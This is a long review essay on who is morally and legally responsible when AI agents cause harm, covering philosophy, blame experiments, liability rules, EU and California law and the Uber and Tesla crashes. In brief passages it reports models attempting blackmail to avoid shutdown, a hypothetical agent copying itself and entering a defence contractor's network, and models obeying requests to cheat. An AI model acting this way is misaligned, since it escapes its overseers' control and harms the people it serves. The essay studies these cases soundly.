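List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) applies the same conditions to AI. List suggests that a company is already a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of chips. If a company can be responsible, then running on electronic hardware does not in principle prevent a system from being responsible too. He did not think that any existing system qualified. A responsible system would have to be what Pettit calls *conversable*, meaning that people can challenge its conduct with moral reasons and it can give reasons in reply.

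Today's models can hold such a conversation. If the clerk tells the appointment agent that a scan was urgent, it can restore the booking and explain its mistake. But moral agency also requires that the agent's judgment guide its action, and an explanation written afterwards is weak evidence that it did. List mentions a proposal for an "ethical black box", a recorder like those on aircraft, which would help investigators find out whether it did.

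The comparison with companies has limits. A company may be conversable only because its members are. List replies that how an entity gets this ability doesn't matter. That seems right about giving reasons, but holding a company responsible also relies on what its members feel, and an AI agent has no members who could be ashamed on its behalf. Although List argues elsewhere that companies have no conscious experiences, when a nurse confronts a hospital's managers about ignored warnings, some of them may be ashamed and change the policy.

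A company also has money, so the hospital group can pay if a court fines it, but the appointment agent owns nothing. List therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take on full responsibility for it, perhaps backed by assets or insurance. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous when there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that transferring liability plausibly fills a gap only where there is already an independent case for holding the group responsible. This second objection is serious, because the hospital group's promise to answer for its agent achieves little unless the group can itself be responsible.

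### The case for blaming a model

*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, 2024) compares two taxi drivers. Travis, a human, cares only about profit. Driving down a narrow lane at night, he sees a man lying in the road. Stopping would delay him and nobody is watching, so he runs the man over. Tesber, a self-driving taxi with the same goal and information, does the same thing. If Travis is to blame because he was indifferent to the man's life, it is hard to see why Tesber is not to blame too.

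Their argument relies on a theory by the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, who hold that people are blameworthy for an act if it is explained by their lacking a desire for something good, such as a desire not to kill. On Arpaly and Schroeder's view, to desire something for its own sake is to have a learning system that treats it as a reward, and some AI systems learn in this way. Tesber desires profit but lacks the desire to avoid killing people, a desire that would have made it stop.

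Altehenger and colleagues add that a missing desire explains an act only if the agent could easily have had that desire. A programmer could have given Tesber the missing desire, but nobody could easily have given a dog or a toddler such a sophisticated desire, so dogs and toddlers are not to blame.

They defend a mild form of blame, which consists of judging Tesber ruthless and disapproving of what it did, without resentment, punishment or a duty to explain. Even this may be too much, because their test makes Tesber's blameworthiness depend partly on how easily its programmers could have changed it, which sounds more like a reason to blame the programmers. The theory also would not apply to the appointment agent, which misread a booking. The agent would resemble Tesber only if it had recognised the scan as urgent and cancelled it anyway to shorten the backlog.

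Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, reach a similar conclusion from a relational account. They think communities confer personhood, much as Timaite and Castelle think communities confer agency. They describe personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately. An AI agent could therefore sign contracts and face sanctions without having a vote, and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

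The main example is an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers. Years after its owner dies, it causes harm, and there is nobody to sue. Maritime law has long dealt with a similar problem. When a ship's owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim. A court could likewise seize an AI agent's funds or shut down its software. Legal personhood can also include protections for the new person. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, because the local Māori regard it as an ancestor to whom they have duties.

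This is a good way to ensure there is someone or something to sue. But arresting a ship works because the ship is valuable, and an AI agent may have nothing worth seizing. Giving an AI agent a status also can't make it fitting to blame the agent, just as it couldn't make it fitting to blame young children.

### The case against

Porter and colleagues exclude AI systems from responsibility because they are not voluntary actors and cannot choose to act otherwise. Fischer and Ravizza would need a further reason, since their learner driver was responsible for her turn even though she could not have made the car go anywhere else. The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä instead compare robots to manipulated people, because engineers gave the robots their goals. Altehenger and colleagues reply that Travis would be just as ruthless if evil neuroscientists had made him so. That is enough to justify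 disapproving of him, though punishing him would still seem unfair.

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that the way most language models are trained prevents them from following norms. To follow norms, an agent must be able to treat some limits as absolute instead of weighing them against other goals, and to stop when it is about to cross one, even if continuing would score better. For example, a pilot stops trusting instruments that contradict each other, but an autopilot keeps calculating from the bad data.

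In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns from these rankings to score answers, and training pushes the first model towards higher scores. Accuracy, politeness and safety are combined into one score, so a gain in one can make up for a loss in another. Sarma concludes that such models are instruments, however sophisticated. In the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented, after asking ChatGPT whether the cases were real. Sarma argues that the lawyers mistakenly treated an instrument as a witness.

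The lawyers certainly made that mistake, but the general argument doesn't work. The score is used in training, and a model in ordinary use does not have to calculate it before each answer. Experiments are needed to find out whether training has left the model with firm limits. Natural selection also shaped human brains by something close to a single measure, reproductive success, and there are still things people won't do. Sarma intends the standard to cover institutions too, so a company that would trade anything for profit would count as an instrument and could not be blamed for its greed.

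In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) start from relations between people. They think holding someone responsible makes sense only if we can imagine that person feeling remorse, and can tell remorse from mere annoyance at the consequences. We tell them apart partly by people's faces and voices. Something that looked like a filing cabinet would give us no comparable way to tell whether it was sorry. A company has no face either, but its chief executive does, which is another way a company's members can supply what a machine lacks.

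Sparrow and Flenady admit that this account is controversial, but their main argument depends only on the conclusion that machines can't be responsible. They combine this conclusion with the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting something means committing oneself to defending it. If a parrot learns to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red, a listener can infer that something red is nearby, but the parrot has not told anyone anything. AI outputs are similar, so they are not testimony. Sparrow and Flenady call this the *testimony gap*.

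Suppose the appointment agent reports that a booking is a duplicate. On this view, the hospital's staff can rely on the report only if a person vouches for the agent. That person need not understand how the agent works. It may be enough that they have watched it perform reliably for a long time and that colleagues have reason to trust their judgment. But if the report turns out to be wrong, that person cannot escape responsibility by pointing to the agent. And if the hospital declares that the clerk vouches for every report, when the clerk cannot check them, this is as unfair to the clerk as blaming them for the cancellations.

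Sparrow and Flenady go too far when they say that a machine's outputs in themselves give no reason for belief. A low thermometer reading is a reason to believe it is cold, at least for someone who knows the thermometer works. Their point about answering for a claim still holds, because a patient who disputes the agent's report needs a person who will defend or withdraw it.

Individualists and relational theorists therefore appear on both sides of this question. Altehenger and colleagues disagree with Sarma, though they all examine what goes on inside the system, and Leibo and colleagues disagree with Sparrow and Flenady, though they all start from social practices. Much of the conflict arises because the two sides mean different things by responsibility. Someone could call Tesber ruthless, let a court seize its earnings, and still deny that it can apologise to the dead man's family or vouch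 for anything.

### Legal duties without personhood

Some legal scholars want to give AI agents duties without settling whether the agents can be responsible. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 article by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings should refuse to break important laws even when their users tell them to, and that the law should impose those duties on the agents directly. If a manager told the appointment agent to delete the records of missed scans, the agent would have a duty to refuse, as a human clerk would. The duty sets a standard for the agent's conduct without implying that the agent has rights or deserves blame when it falls short.

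A duty of this kind must be enforceable against somebody. In a note, List reports a referee's suggestion for how to do this. The law of negligence judges conduct by an objective standard, so a court could find that an AI agent had acted unreasonably without deciding whether it understood anything. The deployer would then pay, much as employers pay for harm their employees do at work.

### Weights, copies and teams

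Anyone who wants to hold the appointment agent responsible has to say what the agent is. It might be the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, but the same weights may be running in hundreds of other hospitals. It might be the running copy that cancelled the scan, but that copy may have shut down when the backlog was clear. If that copy passed some of the work to other agents, the appointment agent might be the whole group.

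*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical homeowner who lets an AI agent speed up her internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and uses a group of cheap agents to survey nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI comes to her door because her home has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody can trace the copy that approved the connection.

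Identifying AI agents poses two problems for the law. *Thin identity* means connecting each AI action to a human who is in charge. *Thick identity* means telling AI agents apart as agents, each with stable goals of its own. Arbel and colleagues think the law needs both, because AI agents make many decisions that no human reviews and sometimes pursue bad goals. In some experiments, models have attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. A penalty can deter an agent only if it sets back the goals that led to the harm, and those goals may not correspond to a single set of weights, copy or team.

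Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the *A-corp*, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold money and computing power, make contracts and be a defendant in court. The law would recognise an action as the A-corp's only if it carried the A-corp's digital certificate, so every such action could be traced to a human owner. The AI systems running the A-corp would have a strong reason to share the certificate only with systems that had the same goals, since others could waste its assets. Badly run A-corps would go bankrupt. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents that take precautions to avoid paying damages, whether or not any of them is conscious.

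The certificate looks useful even without the rest of the scheme. Deterrence is more doubtful, because it assumes that AI agents have long-term goals for which they need resources. A fine next month would not deter an appointment agent whose only goal is to clear today's backlog. Bankruptcy also removes a badly run A-corp only after it has had time to hurt people.

### Whether blaming a model shelters its maker

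Critics worry that if AI systems can be responsible, the companies behind them will say that "the algorithm did it". List himself uses that phrase to describe what he thinks the law must prevent. California has already barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused a harm autonomously.

The worry that blaming a model excuses the company behind it mistakenly treats responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided. On Kaiserman's principle, the company does not become less responsible merely because its model is responsible too. Judging Tesber ruthless should also lead people to ask who put a taxi on the road with no goal except profit. The company could still point to the model to distract from its own role, but that would be a bad excuse.

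Compensation is different, because it matters whose money is at stake. Arbel and colleagues say that an A-corp's owners could still be responsible for harms they could reasonably have averted. But if the hospital group took every reasonable precaution and set up its appointment agent as an A-corp with almost no money, the patient could win a lawsuit against the agent and still have to pay for the consequences of the missed scan herself. To prevent this, the law would have to require the A-corp to carry enough insurance, or make the hospital group pay whatever the A-corp could not.

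## How people assign blame in experiments

Kaiserman's Individualism is a claim about who *is* responsible, but it can also be used to test how people ordinarily judge responsibility. An experiment can vary a story's details about everyone else while keeping one party's own conduct, knowledge and link to the harm the same. People who think as individualists should blame that party equally in every version, while people who think relationally might not.

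### An AI agent that hacks a bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments with British and American participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. In the basic story, a user asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", and it hacks hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame one party more without blaming another less. These were the average ratings in the main versions of the story:

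| What happened | User | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to hack the bank. | 87 | 47 | Not in the story |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose to hack the bank. | 50 | 74 | Not in the story |
| The user only said he hoped to fund a political campaign, and the AI decided by itself to get money and hack the bank. | 49 | 73 | Not in the story |
| The user asked for money, the AI chose to hack the bank, and the developer had not tested it properly. | 36 | 68 | 82 |
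| The user asked for money, a language model planned the hack, and a separate AI tool carried it out. | 28 | 70 (model), 79 (tool) | Not in the story |

People blamed the user far more for ordering the hack than for asking for money, as an individualist would expect. But when he mentioned his campaign and gave no instruction, they blamed him just as much as when he asked for money, even though he could hardly have foreseen a bank robbery.

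The effect of the other parties is harder to reconcile with Individualism. Adding a careless developer lowered the user's blame from 50 to 36, even though in this version the user had also gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised. Describing the AI as two programs lowered his blame to 28, though he had done nothing different. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, because the comparisons are between separate groups of people and the story with the developer left out the political campaign. Still, people seem to have partly excused the user because of the other parties' role, but they did not divide a fixed amount of blame among the parties, as in the pie model that Zimmerman warned against. The AI's rating hardly changed when the developer was added, and a user who had ordered the hack got about 87 whether or not a developer was also at fault.

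The drop in the user's blame gives relational theories little support, since none of them implies that a user is less to blame because his AI system consists of two programs. The participants' judgments depended on who else was in the story, but this does not show that they depended on what the parties owed each other.

Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles, so that an AI told a man to hack the bank and he did it. People gave him 87 for obeying, compared with 47 for the AI that obeyed the same order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to depart from its instructions. If so, this is another judgment about control.

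### How readily people blame the machine

Danaher warned in 2016 that AI could create a *retribution gap*, in which people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody deserves punishment. Kneer and Christen tested part of this idea in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), using a story based on Sparrow's aircraft. A general sends an aircraft to bomb a factory, and the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers. Some participants read about a human pilot and others about an AI pilot, and they rated responsibility from 1 to 7. Kneer and Christen analysed answers from 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany.

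Participants in Kneer and Christen's study held the human pilot more responsible than the AI, but the AI's average rating was still above the middle of the scale. They also held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending the human. The average rating for pilot and general together was about the same in both versions, so people saw no responsibility gap. An individualist could defend the harsher view of the general by arguing that he took a bigger risk with the AI, because he could rely on an experienced human to refuse to commit a war crime. Kneer and Christen did not ask whether anyone should be punished, so their results show that people look for someone responsible but don't show that they want retribution.

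People's answers also depend on which sense of "responsible" they are asked about. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, distinguished eight senses in two experiments, each with about 200 Americans. Participants read about real defendants in Florida. An AI program or a human judge advised on bail in one experiment and decided it in the other.

People blamed the AI and the humans about equally, but thought the humans had more authority and more of a duty to do or oversee the task. Blame and compensation got the lowest ratings, so people didn't necessarily blame either one strongly. They agreed most that the adviser or decision-maker should justify its actions. This fits the relational account's emphasis on giving answers. But people expected a justification from the AI almost as much as from the humans, while Coeckelbergh thinks only a human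 can owe one.

People blame AI less often when they have to apply legal tests. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) taught 199 Americans the basic tests for negligence and had them act as jurors. Each judged two of four cases, which included a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and an AI agent that deleted a business's data. Only 36% assigned any fault to the AI itself in either of their cases.

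The mock jurors also said whether each person or company had caused the harm, had an obligation to prevent it, and could have prevented it. When two parties had both caused the harm unintentionally, the one with more obligation and ability to prevent it got at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% if the shares of fault were shuffled at random. But when two parties had the same obligation and ability, their shares were within ten points of each other in only 37% of comparisons, against 27% by chance. Obligation and ability therefore predict fairly well which party gets more fault, but not how much each gets.

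Nguyen and colleagues showed the jurors how their percentages would affect the victim's compensation. Some jurors learned rules under which a small change in fault could cross a threshold and make a large difference to the payment. Only 10 of their 258 verdicts crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in a control group that had not learned the rules. Most people apparently did not adjust their findings of fault to get the victim a better outcome, as they might have if they thought of blame mainly as a tool.

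### Culture and blame

People in southern Africa and East Asia, where some relational theories come from, may assign blame differently. In a 1999 study, the psychologist Tanya Menon and colleagues compared newspaper reports about rogue traders, who lose their firms huge sums through unauthorised deals. American papers wrote more about the individual trader, while Japanese papers wrote more about the organisation.

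Kneer and Christen's results are only slightly similar. Their Japanese participants clearly held the general responsible whichever pilot he sent, while the Americans and Germans clearly did so only when he sent the AI. But the differences between countries were small, and replacing the human pilot with an AI had much the same effect in all three. The general is an individual, so the study does not test whether Japanese people are more willing to blame a group. All three countries are rich, industrialised democracies, and the results may not hold where Ubuntu is influential.

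### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term *moral crumple zone* for a role in which a person takes the blame for a failure they could barely control. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which protects the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology, and often the company behind it, at the expense of the nearest human.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes Elish's analysis of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Elish argued that the main causes lay in how the pilots and the automation interacted, which no certification covers. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification recognised, so only the pilots could be said to have failed. *Unsafe at any AUC* applies the idea to a nurse whose job is now to check a medical chatbot. When the chatbot recommends a dangerous medicine, people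 blame the nurse for not catching it.

Several experiments suggest that people hold a human more responsible for a team's mistake when the human's teammate is an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 people in total. In the stories participants were given, a two-member team at a bank makes a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants, and nothing indicates which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a 100-point scale. A human member got 7 to 14 points more when the other member was an AI than when it was another human, even when participants imagined being that human. Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their predictions in advance, but the effect appeared in all four experiments.

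In the experiment that measured perceived autonomy, a little under half of the effect was due to people's belief that the human had more autonomy than the AI. That is an individualist reason to blame the human, but the belief may be false. A loan officer may have to approve whatever the AI recommends, or may have only thirty seconds to check each case. A moral crumple zone can therefore arise even when people reason as individualists recommend, if they are wrong about who had control.

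Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, found a similar pattern with cars in which either a human or a machine drives and the other is supposed to step in if necessary. When both failed to avoid a pedestrian, people blamed the human more than the machine, by 17 points out of 100 in an experiment with 786 people and by 13 in another with 382. The machine's score combined ratings of the car and its maker. A machine that was driving received a blame score of 57 when its backup was human and 68 when its backup was another machine, although it made the same mistake. The participants thought humans and machines were equally competent, so a belief that machines are less capable does not explain the difference.

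When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver, whether human or machine. The difference also disappeared in a third experiment with 586 participants, where drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

Victims can end up in a similar position to operators. After the mock jurors gave their first verdicts, Nguyen and colleagues told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault. Jurors had assigned the AI some fault in 97 verdicts, and in 71 of these they now assigned more to the victim, the user or both. Much of this is arithmetic, because dividing the AI's share in proportion to the other shares increases them all. But in 26 verdicts the victim or the user gained more than a proportional division would have given them. In a case about a leaked manuscript, one juror had assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user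 and 15% to the AI. With the AI excluded, the juror raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, but lowered the deployer's to 30%.

Other results count against a general tendency to protect companies. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the developer more than the AI or the user when the developer had neglected its tests, and they mention other studies of self-driving cars in which people blamed the system more than the human. Kneer and Christen's participants assigned blame up the chain of command to the general. The details in each story may explain part of the difference. Carro and Lagnado described exactly what the developer had failed to do, whereas the bank's loan team made an unexplained mistake and there was nobody else in the story to blame. If so, an investigation that establishes what the developer and the deployer neglected could do a lot to protect the nearest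 human from blame.

Operators themselves might not shift responsibility to an AI or its developer. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people supervised a simulated drone through ten critical situations. The experiment tested a support system that limited their choice of actions and sometimes gave bad recommendations. The support system did not change how responsible they thought the drone's AI or its developer was.

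### Delegation and developers' excuses

These judgments are about other people's conduct, mostly in invented stories. Experiments on delegation show what people do when a machine can act for them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid 597 Americans according to the die rolls they reported, so they could earn more by lying. When people reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. When they wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow, about 75% were. The share fell to about 50% when they chose the data to train the machine, and to about 15% when they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The results were similar in a second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate.

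The 15% figure probably exaggerates the dishonesty, because Köbis and colleagues counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating. But the overall pattern is a problem for anyone who excuses users because their instructions were vague, as Carro and Lagnado's participants did in the bank story. Köbis and colleagues found that people also use vague instructions to get a machine to cheat without having to ask. A manager who tells an agent to clear a backlog "whatever it takes" may deserve more blame than the wording suggests.

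Replacing human staff with machines can also remove a safeguard. In a later experiment, people wrote their instructions in ordinary language and were not significantly more likely to ask a machine to cheat than to ask a human. But about half of the humans who received an instruction to cheat fully refused, although they would have earned more by obeying. GPT-4, a model from 2023, overwhelmingly obeyed, as did three models from 2024. Prohibitions written for the specific task reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

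*Excuses, excuses* (2025) reviews studies that asked AI developers about their own moral agency, and relates their answers to the excuses that Thompson and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum associated with the problem of many hands. The developers in these studies also think they are responsible for more than their assigned role. But they lack a professional community that would examine their choices, and their workplaces often make it hard to act on their views. This supports McGeer's idea that people need others to hold them to account, since the developers already accept responsibility in principle. These conditions do not excuse an engineer who knows about a fault and could report it.

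### From how people blame to who is to blame

The philosopher Hyungrae Noh claims that ordinary practice supports distributed responsibility, because people hold both AI systems and the humans around them responsible. People in the experiments did often name several parties, but an individualist can also hold several parties responsible, so this doesn't favour either account. Adding parties also doesn't always reduce the blame each one receives. In the bank story, extra parties reduced blame for the user only when his request had been vague, and adding the developer hardly affected blame for the AI. The findings of Lima and colleagues support Noh better, since their participants cared more about duties and justifications than about blame.

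The evidence has limits that affect both accounts. Participants read what each party did and knew in a vignette, while the parties in real cases dispute those facts. Participants also haven't lost money or missed a scan themselves. The word "responsible" is ambiguous too. Nyilasy and colleagues' participants may have given the human more responsibility because they thought it was the human's job to answer for the team, not because they thought the human was more at fault. This is plausible because Lima and colleagues' participants gave humans more responsibility for the task but no more blame.

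Even perfect evidence about how people assign blame would not establish who deserves it, because response-dependent views also count only fitting reactions. A reaction that changes when an AI system consists of two programs instead of one is a poor guide to what a user deserves. Individualists can treat that change as a mistake, but they should not claim that ordinary judgment always supports their view. Relational theorists need a different experiment that changes only the relationship and keeps everyone's control and knowledge the same. For example, the person who missed the scan could be a patient of the hospital group in one version and a stranger to it in another.

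## How law and real cases divide responsibility

The participants in these experiments only had to rate everyone involved, but courts must also decide who pays or goes to prison. The rules courts apply combine the relational and individualist views of responsibility.

*Fault liability*, which includes negligence, looks the most individualist, but a careless party is liable only if it owed a duty of care to the person suing. In the American case *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), railway guards helped a man onto a moving train and knocked a parcel from his arms. Fireworks inside it exploded, and some scales fell on Helen Palsgraf, who was standing further along the platform. New York's highest court held that the guards might have wronged the man with the parcel but had not wronged her. A relational theorist can point to the idea that negligence is always a wrong to a particular person.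 An individualist can reply that the court based the guards' duty on whose injury they could have foreseen.

*Vicarious liability* makes one party pay for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. If a hospital clerk carelessly cancels a scan, the hospital pays, even if it chose and trained the clerk well. As a theory of blame, this would violate Kaiserman's principle, because the hospital's blame would depend on the clerk's fault. Vicarious liability does not straightforwardly cover an AI agent, which in law is not an employee and cannot be at fault.

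*Product liability* makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, often without proof that anyone was careless. It rests partly on the manufacturer's role, since whoever sells a product is usually in the best position to make it safe.

Individualists can accept all three rules if they treat liability as a way to allocate losses rather than a judgment about who deserves blame.

### A bankrupt deployer

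When several parties are liable, a court needs a rule for dividing the damages among them. Suppose an AI system causes $10 million in damage, and a jury assigns 50% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the deployer and 20% to the user. Their shares are $5 million, $3 million and $2 million. The deployer is bankrupt and pays nothing.

Under *several liability*, each party owes only its own share, so the victim recovers $7 million and bears the other $3 million. Under *joint and several liability*, each party owes the victim the whole amount. She can collect all $10 million from the developer, which can then seek $2 million from the user but is unlikely to recover $3 million from the bankrupt deployer. Some legal systems reduce the developer's burden by splitting the deployer's share between the solvent parties in proportion to their fault, here five to two.

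| Rule | Developer pays | User pays | Victim recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several | $5 million | $2 million | $7 million |
| Joint and several, developer bears the missing share | $8 million | $2 million | $10 million |
| Joint and several, solvent parties split the missing share | $7.14 million | $2.86 million | $10 million |

Several liability is the more individualist rule, because joint and several liability makes what the developer pays depend on the deployer's finances, which have nothing to do with what the developer did or knew. Defenders of joint and several liability answer that somebody has to bear the missing $3 million, and that it should be a party who helped cause the harm rather than the person who suffered it. This argument is convincing when the solvent party was seriously at fault. But the rule is harsher on the user, whom the victim could also pursue for the full $10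 million.

In California, liability is generally joint and several for economic losses, such as medical bills, but only several for pain and suffering. If $6 million of the damage were economic, the victim would recover all of that and 70% of the remaining $4 million, or $8.8 million in total.

### Where liability misses responsibility

*From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025) defines a liability gap as a mismatch between who is legally liable and who is morally responsible, so an uncompensated injury from a lightning strike does not count. A gap could arise if a self-learning drone swerved to avoid a passenger aircraft, crashed and injured a person on the ground. The operator could not have influenced the manoeuvre, and the manufacturer could argue that the drone did exactly what it should. The victim might get no compensation, even though other people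 chose to build and fly the drone.

Custers and colleagues describe four ways in which such a mismatch arises:

- Nobody is liable, as with the drone.
- The wrong party is liable, often the nearest human operator, who ends up in a moral crumple zone.
- Several parties are liable, but each escapes by blaming the others.
- Several legal systems apply, and each party shelters behind the one that suits it. A developer may comply with the law at home while its product does damage in a country where the victim cannot sue it.

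They observe that developers, deployers and users of AI build the product together, since systems keep changing in response to data from use. They would therefore presume every party liable unless it can prove that it had no control at all, and set each party's share according to how much control it had. Some duties would be partial, so an engineer who notices a risk she cannot fix would only have to report it. They would also impose a *fiduciary duty*, like the loyalty a lawyer owes a client, requiring each party to consider the interests of others who are vulnerable to its decisions.

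This theory takes a relational view of duties but divides damages in an individualist way. It would stop companies from referring a victim to one another, because each would have to explain what it controlled. But Custers and colleagues explicitly prefer proportional shares to joint and several liability, so the victim of the bankrupt deployer would still lose $3 million. The presumption also covers too many people, since even the clerk who told the appointment agent to clear a backlog had some control. In their abstract, the test is instead whether a party owed a duty of care, which would excuse the clerk more easily. They concede that their approach may discourage innovation and tempt companies to learn as little as possible about their own systems.

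### New rules in Europe and California

Custers and colleagues saw the proposed AI Liability Directive as a sign that the European Union was moving toward their position. The directive would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. A month after their paper appeared, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims who want to prove fault must therefore rely on national law.

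The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. A manufacturer is liable for death, injury and some other losses if its product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Courts can take into account that a product keeps learning after its release, and a manufacturer can be liable for defects that arise later from its own updates. If a case is so technical that the victim would have excessive difficulty proving that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume either one once the victim has shown that it is likely. When several businesses are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable.

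The directive resolves much of Matthias's worry about learning machines, at least for compensation. The maker of his elevator could no longer escape liability just by showing that the elevator had changed its own settings. The executive who missed his meeting would still get nothing, because the directive does not cover purely financial losses. In most countries, manufacturers still have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The patient whose scan was cancelled could sue the lab over defective software if the delay injured her. She could normally sue the hospital group only for negligence, unless it had substantially modified the agent and so become a manufacturer itself.

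The EU's AI Act assigns duties in advance. Providers, who develop AI systems or have them developed and market them under their own name, must assess the risks of high-risk systems, document how they work and give deployers usable instructions. Deployers must follow those instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it. A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. These duties are role responsibilities in Hart's sense. Breaching them can lead to fines but does not by itself entitle a victim to compensation. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

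California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was more at fault. An individualist should approve, since responsibility on that view depends on causation, foreseeability and fault, and the system's autonomy settles none of these. But the statute only removes a defense, so if everyone took care and the product had no defect, the victim still has nobody to sue successfully.

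### The Uber death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object, and each time it lost its record of where she had been heading. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing the road outside a pedestrian crossing. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving, and had delayed any emergency manoeuvre by one second to avoid braking for false alarms. A few months before the crash, it had also cut the number of people in each test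 car from two to one.

Vasquez was looking down for much of the journey. Investigators concluded she had been streaming a television show on her phone, although her lawyers said she was only listening to it. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed four contributing factors: Uber's weak safety procedures, its poor supervision of drivers, Arizona's lax oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there.

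Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks, on confidential terms. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment. A judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez is only partly a moral crumple zone, though people often cite her as a textbook case. The board thought that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. Vasquez had accepted the job of watching the road, so an individualist can reasonably hold her responsible. The individualist objects that the prosecution stopped with her, because her fault does not reduce Uber's. A person alone in a self-driving car would predictably lose concentration, and Uber had removed both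 the second person and the backup brakes.

A company can be at fault even if prosecutors don't charge it, since criminal guilt requires much stronger proof than civil liability. But the decision not to charge Uber left a convicted employee as the only public culprit. A relational theorist would also object that Uber's settlement with Herzberg's family bought silence as well as compensating them, and that the public explanation came from federal investigators. And because Arizona had used light regulation to attract companies, Young would give the state some responsibility for changing the arrangement.

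### Benavides v. Tesla

One evening in April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

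McGee admitted that he had been careless and settled with the victims separately. At the 2025 trial in Miami, Tesla argued that he alone was to blame, especially because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The victims' lawyers replied that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, did too little to check that they were paying attention, and encouraged them to trust it too much. McGee testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle.

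The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $42.6 million. It then added $200 million in punitive damages, which exist to punish a defendant and deter others. Tesla said it would appeal.

Florida abolished joint and several liability for most such cases in 2006, so Tesla did not have to cover McGee's $86.4 million. For an individualist, this is about as good as a legal verdict gets, because the jury looked at what each party did, found both at fault, and did not overlook Tesla's carelessness because McGee's was obvious. As in the clinic case, the percentages divide the losses and do not measure blame. The punitive award, nearly five times Tesla's share of the compensation, is a better guide to what the jury thought of Tesla.

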